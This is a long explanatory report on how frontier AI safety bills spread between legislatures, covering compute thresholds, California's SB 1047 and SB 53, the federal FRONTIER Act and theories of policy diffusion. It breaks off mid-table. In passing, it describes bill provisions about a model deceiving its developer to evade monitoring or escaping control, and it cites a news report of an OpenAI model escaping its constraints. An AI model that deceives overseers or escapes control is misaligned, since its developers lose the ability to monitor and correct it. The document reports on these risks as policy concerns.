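# How Frontier AI Safety Bills Spread Between National Legislatures

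## What is a frontier AI safety bill, and what counts as its spread?

A frontier AI safety bill is a proposed law that places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to prevent death or damage on a very large scale. Since 2023, legislators in several countries have drafted such bills from a small set of provisions: a threshold of computing power above which the law applies, a published safety plan, a deadline for reporting serious failures, outside audits, powers to shut a model down and, most restrictively, a ban on building AI that surpasses human abilities. These provisions are often similar across countries, sometimes with identical figures, but similarity alone does not show that one legislature borrowed from another, or which of them came first.

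### Frontier models and how lawmakers measure them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks. Developers train such a model by having computers process vast amounts of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Capability is awkward to write into a statute because nobody can measure it before the model exists, and the ranking of models changes from month to month. Most bills therefore define a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it.

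Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), or single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication, used to train a model. The usual threshold in American bills is 10^26 operations. California's frontier law uses that figure and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the law in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

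Published summaries sometimes wrongly describe this count as a speed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an otherwise careful comparison of nine American and international frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, defines FLOPs as operations "per second". A modern AI chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. Ten thousand such chips running at full speed would reach the threshold of 10^26 total operations in about 116 days, and twenty thousand would reach it in 58. If the threshold were a speed, a developer would need 100 billion of these chips running at once to reach it, so the law would cover nobody.

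Few models exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put three models above it (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The European Union's strictest duties start at 10^25. Epoch AI's figures are outside estimates, since developers seldom publish how much compute they used in training.

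A compute threshold is attractive because developers can tell before training begins whether the rules will apply, and outsiders can check. California's law directs the state's technology department to consider both points when it reviews the state's definition. But compute is only a proxy for danger. Governor Gavin Newsom raised that objection in 2024 when he vetoed an earlier, stricter California bill, warning that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the ones it covered.

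### How these bills differ from other AI laws

Most AI legislation deals with subjects other than frontier safety. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills introduced and 131 enacted in US states during 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) reports that California alone enacted more than a dozen AI laws that year, and its frontier law was one of them.

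A frontier AI safety bill regulates a model's developer based on what the model could do, in anyone's hands or on its own. Deepfake laws instead forbid an act. For example, the AI Fraud Accountability Act, one of the bills in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), would prohibit certain kinds of digital impersonation, whatever model the impersonator used. Chatbot laws protect users, often children. Laws on hiring tools govern how employers choose among applicants, and the EU's AI Act includes hiring in a broad set of "high-risk" uses. A firm that screens job applicants with a modest model would be subject only to the hiring law, while a laboratory that has trained an enormous model but released it to no one might be subject only to the frontier law.

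The line between frontier safety bills and other AI bills is not always clear. Utah's HB 286, a 2026 bill described in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), combined a frontier safety plan with a child-protection plan for popular chatbots. Frontier bills also differ in approach. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would require government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Law firm Crowell & Moring's review *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds emerging bipartisan support for measures ranging from mandatory kill switches to bans on superintelligence.

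### One bill in plain words

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a useful example because it contains most of the common parts. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. The bill, which is not law, would sort developers into three tiers, and each tier would also carry the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

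| Tier | Who falls in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending across three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register with the government; report regularly on risks from internal use |
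| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending across three years | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed outside body, with a report at least every six months |

The bill aims to prevent "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable chance that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of three ways. It might help someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. It might, with no meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might escape the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that anyone could find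 elsewhere and falls in a company's share price.

The developer's central duty is to publish a safety framework that explains how it tests for dangerous abilities, what level of ability it treats as too risky, how it protects the model's weights from theft and how it decides whether to release a model. An outside auditor checks each year whether the company did what its framework promised, while a licensed outside assessor judges whether the framework is good enough. The bill counts a framework as good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company could pass the audit by following a weak framework, and only the assessor would have grounds to object.

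Developers would have to report some incidents even when no catastrophe has occurred. A developer would have 72 hours to report stolen weights, a loss of control over a model, or a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk. If lives were in immediate danger, it would have to alert law enforcement within 24 hours. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive the reports, set the minimum contents of frameworks and license the assessors. The US Attorney General could sue for up to $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counting as a new one. State attorneys general who opted in could also sue.

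Outside checks are the least typical part of a frontier AI safety bill. All nine frameworks that CSIS compared include obligations to write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. The frameworks differ on whether to require outside evaluation, and legislators in both California and New York added such a requirement to a bill and later removed it.

### What counts as spread

Political scientists call the spread of laws between governments policy diffusion. The standard definition comes from *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett 2006), a study of why so many countries turned to markets and democracy in the late twentieth century. It defines diffusion as occurring when earlier choices in other countries systematically affect a government's own decision, and it assumes that each government decided alone unless evidence shows otherwise.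 It follows, as Gilardi (2016) explains in *Four Ways We Can Improve Policy Diffusion Research*, that a policy's presence in many places does not by itself establish diffusion, which is a process of influence.

When similar frontier provisions turn up in two legislatures, or turn up in one and fail in another, there are five possibilities to separate.

*Copying* means that drafters reused another text with little change. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk almost word for word as California does, including the clause on theft by "false pretense". The match is unlikely to be a coincidence. There is also direct evidence of copying, since Trahan's office said the bill would federalize the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

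*Adaptation* means that drafters kept the design but changed the terms. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, while the House bill gives them 72 hours. California counts stolen weights or a loss of control as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured, and the House drafters removed that condition.

*Deliberate rejection* requires evidence that lawmakers considered a legislative model and turned it down, so a legislature that has never discussed the subject doesn't count. Utah's HB 286 used California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue and cleared a state House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, Broadband Breakfast reports. This sequence suggests that senators rejected the bill under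 outside pressure, though they may have had their own reasons.

*Independent invention* is when two legislatures reach the same rule without looking at each other. The 72-hour deadline could easily arise this way. CSIS notes that rules on data breaches and on attacks against critical infrastructure sometimes use the same period, so two drafters could each have taken it from their own country's cybersecurity law.

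A *shared response to one event* can look like copying because several governments act at once. In the week the FRONTIER Act appeared, news broke that an OpenAI model had escaped its constraints (Los Angeles Times, *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*, 2026). One co-sponsor, Erin Houchin, cited the escape in the bill's announcement (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). But on 4 June, seven weeks earlier, Obernolte and Trahan had already released a draft with safety rules for the largest models. The escape therefore cannot explain why the sponsors set out to write such rules, though it may have won the bill attention or votes.

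Real cases can be hard to classify. CSIS argues that the American and European frameworks evolved together because the same experts, companies and campaigners worked on several of them at once. The definition used by Simmons and colleagues allows for private go-betweens but still requires that one government's choice affected another's. An adviser who takes the same idea to two governments in the same month produces matching texts even though neither government influenced the other.

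### From a speech to an enforced rule

Influence also comes in degrees. A minister can easily praise a foreign law in a speech, but introducing a bill takes one willing legislator, and passing it takes a majority. A decree, meaning an order or regulation from the executive, often sets the numbers that a statute leaves open, and is sometimes issued without a statute. A rule is fully in force only when an authority collects the required reports and acts against developers who fail to file them.

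Evidence of spread at an early stage of legislation is a poor guide to later stages. Gilardi cites research by Karch and Rosenthal showing that members of Congress are more likely to sponsor a national version of a policy their home state already has, but that this effect fades as the bill advances. Counting introduced bills will therefore exaggerate how far an idea has spread.

Most frontier bills in national legislatures have not advanced past introduction. In parliamentary systems, many are private member's bills, which legislators introduce without government backing and which seldom become law. In the United States, committees are the first obstacle. Saxena reports that Obernolte and Trahan's original 269-page draft would have gone to as many as eight committees, so the sponsors split it into separate bills. By mid-September 2026, none had reached the House floor. LegiScan's *US HB9925*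 (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Any bill still pending when a Congress ends in January lapses, and a member has to reintroduce it.

President Donald Trump has favoured letting the industry police itself, and in September 2026 he signed a largely voluntary accord with the heads of the main AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Those majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto.

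State laws and executive orders belong in a report on national legislatures because much of the bills' text began in them. CSIS traces the threshold in most American state bills to President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, and the threshold remained in use after Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California, New York and Illinois then enacted frontier laws while Congress debated. State rules have moved to the federal level before. Gilardi, drawing on earlier research, gives the example of strict environmental standards that California introduced and the federal government later adopted. State laws also shape the national debate because much of the dispute in Congress is about whether a federal act should replace them, which is called preemption, or set a minimum that states can exceed.

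### Landmarks, October 2023 to December 2026

- **October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with its threshold of 10^26 operations.
- **June 2024:** The European Union enacts its AI Act.
- **September 2024:** Newsom vetoes SB 1047, the stricter California bill, which included a shutdown requirement.
- **December 2024:** South Korea's National Assembly passes its AI Basic Act.
- **1 July 2025:** The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
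- **29 September 2025:** California enacts SB 53, the first US state law specifically on frontier AI safety.
- **December 2025:** Trump signs an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws; New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, the state's frontier law.
- **20 March 2026:** The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard.
- **23 July 2026:** Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act.
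- **19 November 2026:** Trahan outlines a rewrite that would let stronger state laws survive, Broadband Breakfast reports.
- **4 December 2026:** Democrats are preparing to pursue AI guardrails when they take control of Congress in January, Associated Press reports.

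## Why would one legislature borrow from another?

Political scientists studied this question in American states long before anyone drafted an AI bill. *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States* (Walker, 1969) examines how 88 kinds of programme, from highway departments to civil rights commissions, spread across the country. One of its examples is a fair trade law that California passed in 1931, which let manufacturers set minimum retail prices. Twenty states passed close copies, and ten of them reproduced two serious typographical errors from the original.

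Walker argued that lawmakers have too little time to work out every problem afresh, so they reason by analogy and look for another state that seems to have solved it. He scored each state by how early it tended to adopt new programmes, on a scale where 1 would mean always first. New York scored highest at 0.656 and Mississippi lowest at 0.298, and large, rich, urban states generally moved early. The rest mostly watched a "league" of states they thought comparable. Missouri's school officials, for example, measured themselves against Arkansas and Oklahoma rather than better-funded Illinois. A neighbour's law could also make it awkward to refuse a similar one. In the 1940s Governor Walter Edge of New Jersey wanted more time to study an anti-discrimination bill, but decided he could not wait once New York had passed one.

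Dolowitz and Marsh (2000), in *Learning from abroad*, use a broader term, policy transfer, for any use of knowledge about policies, institutions or ideas from one political setting, past or present, to develop those of another. Including past settings matters for AI because the compute threshold remained in use after the executive order it came from had ended. But the framework identifies borrowing without explaining why it happens, and *Politics, Power and Policy transfer* criticises it as too broad to yield a robust theory.

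Simmons and colleagues sorted the reasons for borrowing into four mechanisms. A government may learn from the results of another's policy, or compete with the other for business. It may emulate a government it admires or regards as a peer, whatever the results. Or a stronger power may coerce it. They mostly studied governments loosening control, but *The International Diffusion of Competition Laws* examines the same four mechanisms for antitrust law, a form of regulation that spread from around twenty countries in 1980 to over a hundred in 2006.

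### Smoking laws in 675 American cities

The mechanisms are hard to tell apart because most of them lead to the same visible result, a government adopting a policy after its neighbours do. Shipan and Volden (2008) tried to separate them in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*. They followed the 675 largest US cities from 1975 to 2000 and recorded when each first restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and young people's access to cigarettes. For each policy, they estimated a city's odds of adoption in each year until it adopted. They also controlled for factors such as income, education, smoking rates and tobacco production, to reduce the risk of mistaking similar choices by similar cities for influence.

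| Mechanism | What Shipan and Volden measured | Change in the odds of adoption, with each mechanism tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's population already living under a local law of the same kind | 49% higher for each extra ten percentage points |
| Competition | Population of cities within ten miles that lacked the law, relative to the city's own | 33% lower for a rise of one standard deviation |
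| Emulation | Whether the nearest larger city in the state had the law | Three times as high |
| Coercion | Whether the state had its own law, and whether it preempted local ones | 26% lower with a state law; 94% lower with preemption |

In a model that included all four effects, each one remained, but emulation shrank the most. A larger neighbour's law raised the odds of adoption by about 58% instead of tripling them. Much of what had looked like copying one big city was learning from cities across the state. Measured with a two-year delay, the emulation effect was only about half as strong, while learning and competition lost less than a quarter of their strength.

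Smaller cities were also more influenced by what the nearest larger city did. In a city of 50,000 people, the odds of adoption were 59% higher if the nearest larger city had already acted. In a city of 500,000 they were 34% higher, and at about 1.2 million the effect disappeared. Bigger cities learned more from others' experience and worried less about losing customers to their neighbours. State preemption stopped both large and small cities from adopting.

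These figures do not carry over to national parliaments, which have no state government above them and far fewer cases to count. Another weakness is that Shipan and Volden had no data on how well each city's law worked, so they measured only the opportunity to learn, meaning how many people already lived under such laws. They defend this measure by pointing out that antismoking laws proved effective and that cities rarely repealed them, but nobody can yet say the same of frontier AI laws.

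### Learning

To learn from another legislature's law, a legislature needs to see its results, and frontier AI laws have produced very few. California's law dates only from September 2025. Time alone will not solve the problem, because these laws exist to prevent rare disasters, and a year without one is weak evidence that they work.

A year without an AI catastrophe is weak evidence that a safety law works. Simmons and colleagues describe one model of learning, Bayesian updating, in which people revise the probability they give to a hypothesis as evidence comes in. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 2% if the law is useless and 1% if it works. A legislator who starts out thinking these equally likely should raise the probability that the law works from 50% to 50.3% after one year without a catastrophe, and to only about 52.5% after ten.

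Evidence about a policy's effects may take months or years to appear. Legislators can learn sooner whether companies publish safety frameworks, whether regulators receive incident reports and roughly what compliance costs. Political lessons come fastest. As Shipan and Volden point out, a government that only wants to know how to get a policy passed has all the information it needs on the day another government passes it.

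If learning drives the spread of frontier laws, the borrowers should be latecomers with expert staff who wait for the first reports from places that have already legislated. They should also favour provisions with visible output, such as incident reporting. Taylor Owen of McGill University described this kind of learning in June 2026, telling AFP in a story carried by Malay Mail that Canada was late to the subject, so the core of its chatbot bill could draw on what many other countries had tried. But chatbots harm people in everyday use, which gives lawmakers far more to study than a catastrophe that has not happened. If a frontier bill repeats a foreign provision that has not yet taken effect, its sponsors can have learned at most that the provision can pass, because it has no results to study.

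### Competition

Economic rivalry can spread a rule or hold it back. Walker wrote in 1969 that the fear of driving industry away was among the most common arguments against regulating business in state legislatures. The smoking study found the same hesitation among cities, which waited for their neighbours to go first. But governments also copy rivals to keep up with them. Simmons and colleagues report a study of investment treaties, which offer foreign investors legal protection. Developing countries were much more likely to sign one when their main competitors for trade and investment had done so.

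Simmons and colleagues argue that researchers should therefore trace whether a country responds to its particular competitors, rather than just measure how open its economy is to trade, as many earlier studies did. In frontier AI, the pressure should be greatest on countries that have laboratories to lose or a realistic hope of attracting some. These countries would likely act when a direct rival does, and would weaken or drop the requirements that cost developers most, such as third-party audits or government approval before release. They might still copy a rival's definitions and reporting forms, since matching paperwork saves companies money.

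The strength of this pressure depends on whom the law covers. If it covers only developers based in the country, a laboratory can escape it by moving abroad. Moving doesn't help if the law covers every developer that offers a model there, and the government's main worry becomes that companies will withhold their products. Competition for laboratories would therefore be a poor explanation for why a country with no frontier developers, and no prospect of any, refused to borrow a bill. It would also be a poor explanation for why a legislature passed an expensive audit rule when none of its rivals had one.

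### Emulation

A government that emulates another cares more about who passed a law than about what the law did. Shipan and Volden call this imitation and compare it to jumping off the garage roof because an older brother did. Learning is more like avoiding a hot burner after watching someone else touch it.

Governments sometimes emulate policies they lack the means to carry out. Simmons and colleagues cite research by Strang and Chang, who found that many countries ratified international labour treaties guaranteeing welfare rights, but that ratification raised welfare spending only in developed countries. Walker gives an example from Oklahoma, where the legislature followed other states in creating a civil rights commission and then gave it $2,500 to operate.

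In frontier AI, the likely emulators are smaller countries and countries that share a language or legal tradition with the one they follow. They will probably act soon after the leader does, because emulation fades quickly, and copy the most recognisable parts of its law, such as a well-known threshold or the name of a new institute. A parliament that adopts the 10^26 threshold when no domestic company is anywhere near it may be emulating, but it may also want to regulate foreign developers or spare them a second definition, so the threshold alone is weak evidence of emulation. The parliament's later actions are more informative. If it gives the regulator money and staff, or changes the borrowed terms and explains why, international standing is unlikely to be its only motive.

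### Coercion

According to Simmons and colleagues, to show coercion a researcher has to identify a powerful actor that wants the policy and the channel through which it applies pressure. The countries that adopt the policy should also be those that depend on that actor. The pressure may be a threat of force, but more often it is economic, such as a condition attached to a loan or a trade agreement.

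A government coerced into adopting frontier AI rules would probably depend heavily on a stronger partner's market or technology. It would probably act around the time of a negotiation and adopt the provisions its partner cares about, even if they don't suit its own situation. Coercion can also stop a law, as the White House tried to do with Utah's HB 286. A bill finished before any pressure began would be evidence against coercion. Motives are still hard to establish, because the weaker side sometimes welcomes the pressure. Simmons and colleagues cite the political scientist James Vreeland's argument that governments often accept loans from the International Monetary Fund because they want someone else to impose the conditions.

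Within a federal country, preemption is the most direct form of coercion, and it can unexpectedly prompt state or local governments to pass more laws before it takes effect. Shipan and Volden cite a study of North Carolina, where a preemption law on smoking gave local governments three months to pass rules that would survive it. They passed 89, compared with 16 in all the years before. If Congress passed an AI preemption law with a similar grace period, states could rush to pass frontier AI laws, and anyone counting enactments could mistake the effect of the deadline for enthusiasm about regulation.

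### The Brussels effect

A large market can change what other countries do without threatening them. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the European Union's version of this power the Brussels effect. The effect is *de facto* when companies apply EU rules to products they sell elsewhere, and *de jure* when other governments enact similar rules. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) credits the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, with both forms and draws on Bradford's work to forecast the AI Act's effects.

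The *de facto* form depends on five conditions, including these three. The market must be so large that companies would rather comply than leave it. The regulator must be able to write workable rules and enforce them. The rules must be stricter in some respect than those elsewhere, since otherwise companies would already comply with them.

The fourth condition is an inelastic target, meaning one that the rules will not easily drive away. Siegmann and Anderljung apply this to demand. If compliance makes a product more expensive or less capable and European customers stop buying it, companies have less reason to stay. The last condition is non-divisibility. A company will sell the compliant version everywhere if running two versions would cost more than it saved. This is most likely when the rule affects a basic design choice made early in development, because the company would then have to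 maintain two products from that point on.

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, almost two years before the EU enacted the AI Act, so they worked from the European Commission's proposal. They tentatively expected both forms of the Brussels effect for parts of the law. The proposal's main duties fell on "high-risk" uses, which made up 5% to 15% of the EU's AI market by the estimate they cite. They thought companies were particularly likely to apply the EU's rules abroad to medical devices, some systems for managing workers and certain legal software, but less likely to do so for credit scoring and many government uses, where markets tend to be regional. They thought the duties on risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity were likely to spread in this way.

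They described four routes by which other governments might come to enact similar rules:

- A government might think the EU's text good and consistent with its own aims.
- The EU might promote its approach in international bodies.
- Companies that already followed EU rules worldwide would find a matching domestic law less of a burden.
- The EU might reward imitation, for instance through trade rules.

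Close trading partners were the most likely to follow the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung thought China was more likely to do so than the United States, because China had adopted many EU-inspired laws before. However, they did not expect China to protect individuals against the state's own use of AI. They doubted that American or Chinese rules would spread as far as European ones, because the United States was unlikely to pass anything stricter than the EU and companies often made separate products for China already.

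The forecast bears only indirectly on frontier safety laws. The Commission's proposal did not class foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which developers build many products, as high-risk. Siegmann and Anderljung foresaw that legislators might add rules for these models, and legislators later did. They also thought that developers might make such models meet EU requirements by default, so that products built on them would comply. But they could not assess frontier duties that nobody had yet written. Their summary also mentioned in passing a possible "California Effect", in which the state's AI rules would shape federal ones. California's law later shaped the FRONTIER Act, so this remark has held up better than their doubts about American influence.

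Bradford's conditions fit some frontier provisions better than others. A developer trains a frontier model once, at great expense, so safety work done during training serves every market, and anyone can read a framework published for European regulators. But a company can easily send incident reports only to a European office. Siegmann and Anderljung expected worldwide compliance to encourage other legislatures to imitate European law by making imitation easier, but a government could just as well decide that companies were already following the European rules and that it needed no law of its own.

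### People who carry bills between capitals

The four mechanisms describe how governments react to one another more than how people carry ideas between them. For example, Walker notes that after the typing errors in California's fair trade law came to light, seventeen states copied the Arkansas statute instead, with few changes or none. Arkansas had reproduced a model written by the National Association of Retail Druggists, so anyone comparing only the statutes would have named Arkansas as the source and missed the association's role.

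Experts play a similar role, with more scholarly standing. Simmons and colleagues discuss them under both learning and emulation, describing them as communities of specialists who define a problem and then offer governments a solution. Their best-known example is the American-trained economists who helped liberalise Latin American economies. The direction of influence is uncertain even in that case, because governments that already wanted free markets may have sent their officials to study in Chicago.

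Frontier AI has a small community of this kind, whose members work on several countries' laws. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, December 2024) reported on a meeting of experts convened by the University of Oxford. It urged Britain to act while the field was still "relatively empty", so that its bill could become the model for others, and used the phrase "London Effect" for one way a domestic law could shape conduct abroad. Siegmann and Anderljung thanked Haydn Belfield and Robert Trager, who both co-wrote the report, for comments on their study of the EU. This overlap gave the same ideas a route to both London and Brussels, though it does not prove that either document changed a law.

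In the Oxford report, experts advised a government to write a law partly so that others would borrow it. Theories of diffusion mostly explain why governments borrow laws, but the would-be exporter can also have motives.

Advocacy groups carry proposals too, and they choose where to take them. In Shipan and Volden's data, cities were if anything more likely to restrict smoking in states where tobacco companies employed a larger share of the lobbyists. Shipan and Volden tentatively suggest that campaigners who saw no hope of a state law turned to city governments. AI safety campaigners who face a hostile Congress have the same reason to try state legislatures or foreign parliaments, and the advocacy group ControlAI works in several countries.

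Passing a law at a lower level of government does not always help it pass at a higher one. In *Bottom-Up Federalism*, Shipan and Volden (2006) asked whether city smoking laws made state laws more likely by building momentum, or less likely by reducing the pressure for state action. The effect depended on the state. According to the Ford School's *Health policy diffusion both horizontal and vertical*, local policies led to state laws in states with professional legislatures and strong networks of health advocates. If Congress works the same way, state frontier AI laws will not lead to a federal one unless organised groups press for it.

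### Learning from failure

Legislatures can also learn what to avoid. In negative diffusion, a policy's failure in one place makes another government less likely to adopt it, or leads that government to adopt it without the part that failed. In a 1996 article, Dolowitz and Marsh listed negative lessons among the things governments take from each other.

Lawmakers can see frontier AI legislation fail much sooner than they can see it succeed. A veto or a missed deadline is public immediately, but nobody can identify a catastrophe that a law prevented. The early lessons are therefore likely to be discouraging, and many will be about politics rather than safety. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, drafters elsewhere saw that a bill with a shutdown requirement could pass the legislature and still be vetoed in California, where much of the industry is based. Because the requirement never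 took effect, they could not learn whether it would have made models safer.

People also choose which failures to notice. Simmons and colleagues describe Lee and Strang's study of public employment cuts in developed countries. Governments responded strongly to evidence that cuts had helped other economies and largely ignored evidence that a bigger public sector was good for growth, because the prevailing economic theory favoured cuts. Lawmakers could treat AI laws similarly. Those who expect regulation to fail may see an EU delay as proof, while supporters may blame the drafting.

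The best evidence of negative diffusion would be lawmakers saying on record that they removed a provision from a draft bill because it had failed abroad. Without such a record, competition between countries may explain the removal equally well. A minister might drop an audit requirement because audits elsewhere had found nothing useful, or because a laboratory had threatened to leave, and the final text of the bill would be the same.

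## How did the American state template take shape?

In July 2026 Illinois became the third American state to enact a frontier AI law, after California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as using "the same core regulatory template". The template is much milder than the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and New York's legislators accepted it only after passing a stricter bill.

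### A federal order and a set of company promises

Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to notify the federal government when they trained a model above a compute threshold, and to share the results of their safety tests. It did not require them to publish a safety plan. The order measured compute in "integer or floating-point operations", a phrase that the California, New York and Illinois laws all use to define a frontier model. CSIS calls the order the first internationally influential document on governing frontier AI.

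AI companies first promised to test their models and set up safety protocols in a voluntary agreement, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Twenty leading developers signed it in May 2024, around the time of an AI summit in Seoul. CSIS thinks the text probably came out of negotiations with the companies in the weeks before the summit, which would explain why it left them so much discretion.

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, was already pursuing California's first frontier bill, SB 1047, before the Seoul commitments were made. An April 2024 version, California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would have set up a Frontier Model Division to review yearly certification reports from developers. It would also have begun work on CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research.

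### SB 1047 and the veto

By the time SB 1047 reached the governor, a Board of Frontier Models had replaced the division. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill, summarises the final version of SB 1047. That version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a safety protocol, protection against theft and the ability to shut the whole system down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

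The bill would also have required an independent auditor, and companies that rent out computing power would have had to check whether a customer meant to train a covered model. A developer whose model caused death, injury or serious damage could have been fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome.

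Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, supported SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic first asked for changes. After winning some of them, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that the state should act before a catastrophe occurred, and he accepted that California might need to do so alone. But he made three objections to the design:

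- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could create a "false sense of security" about smaller ones.
- The bill ignored where a model was used. It applied strict standards even to basic functions, without asking whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.
- It did not rest on an empirical study of what AI systems could do and how their abilities were developing.

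He then appointed a working group to supply that evidence. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

### How SB 53 answered the governor

The group published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. The report recommended transparency about risks, incident reporting, independent evaluation and whistleblower protections, but did not endorse a particular bill. Three weeks later Senator Scott Wiener added transparency requirements to SB 53, which already contained whistleblower protections and CalCompute. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, credited the working group and described the new duties as codifying the Seoul commitments.

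Anthropic published its own proposal for a transparency law at about the same time, and offered it to federal, state and foreign legislators. SB 1047 had already required developers to release a redacted safety protocol, so the idea of a published safety framework can't have come from Anthropic's proposal. But legislators could see from the proposal which duties a leading developer would accept. In a letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. It argued that without a law, competition could push laboratories to cut back their safety programmes. Anthropic also had little to lose, since by its own account it already followed most of the practices the bill required.

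European law had some influence too. The Assembly committee wrote that SB 53 drew inspiration from SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the working group's report. The group had cited the EU's law as an example of flexibility because it lets regulators consider factors other than compute, such as a model's number of users. An earlier draft of SB 53 had some of this flexibility, letting California's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but legislators removed that power. The removal is consistent with CSIS's doubt that a Brussels effect explains the resemblance between American and European frontier rules.

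It was one of many changes legislators made in the bill's last weeks to reduce opposition. They also dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the revenue level at which the heavier duties begin from $100 million to $500 million. They removed whistleblower protection for contractors and the requirement that developers publish risk assessments of models used only inside the company.

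SB 53 addressed Newsom's third objection directly, since it followed a study he had commissioned. It only partly addressed the second, because it still applies regardless of where a model is used, though a duty to disclose is easier to justify for routine uses than a strict safety standard. The first objection remained largely unaddressed. The bill's main duties apply only to developers with both very large models and very large revenues, so a small company with a dangerous model can fall outside them.

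The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, CCIA and TechNet, complained that SB 53 regulated developers by size rather than models by risk. They quoted the working group's warning that thresholds based on a company's characteristics could miss firms such as DeepSeek, a small Chinese developer with influential models. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may then need another law. It also directs the Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year. Newsom signed it despite the complaint, which suggests that he had been troubled more by SB 1047's burden on developers than by its failure to cover small models.

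California lets outside groups formally sponsor a legislator's bill, and Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. The state's labour federation, the Future of Life Institute and the University of California also supported it. The Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it, while the three business groups that had quoted the working group opposed it unless legislators made further changes. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the September amendments. The Senate passed an earlier version 37 to 0 and approved the final one 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

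### Whom the law binds

Several summaries wrongly say that these laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. CSIS makes this mistake about SB 53, as do Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, about New York's law and Capitol News Illinois about the Illinois one. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) correctly reported that New York's incident reporting rules cover both big and small models. All three laws have two tiers. California's work like this:

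| Developer | Main duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|
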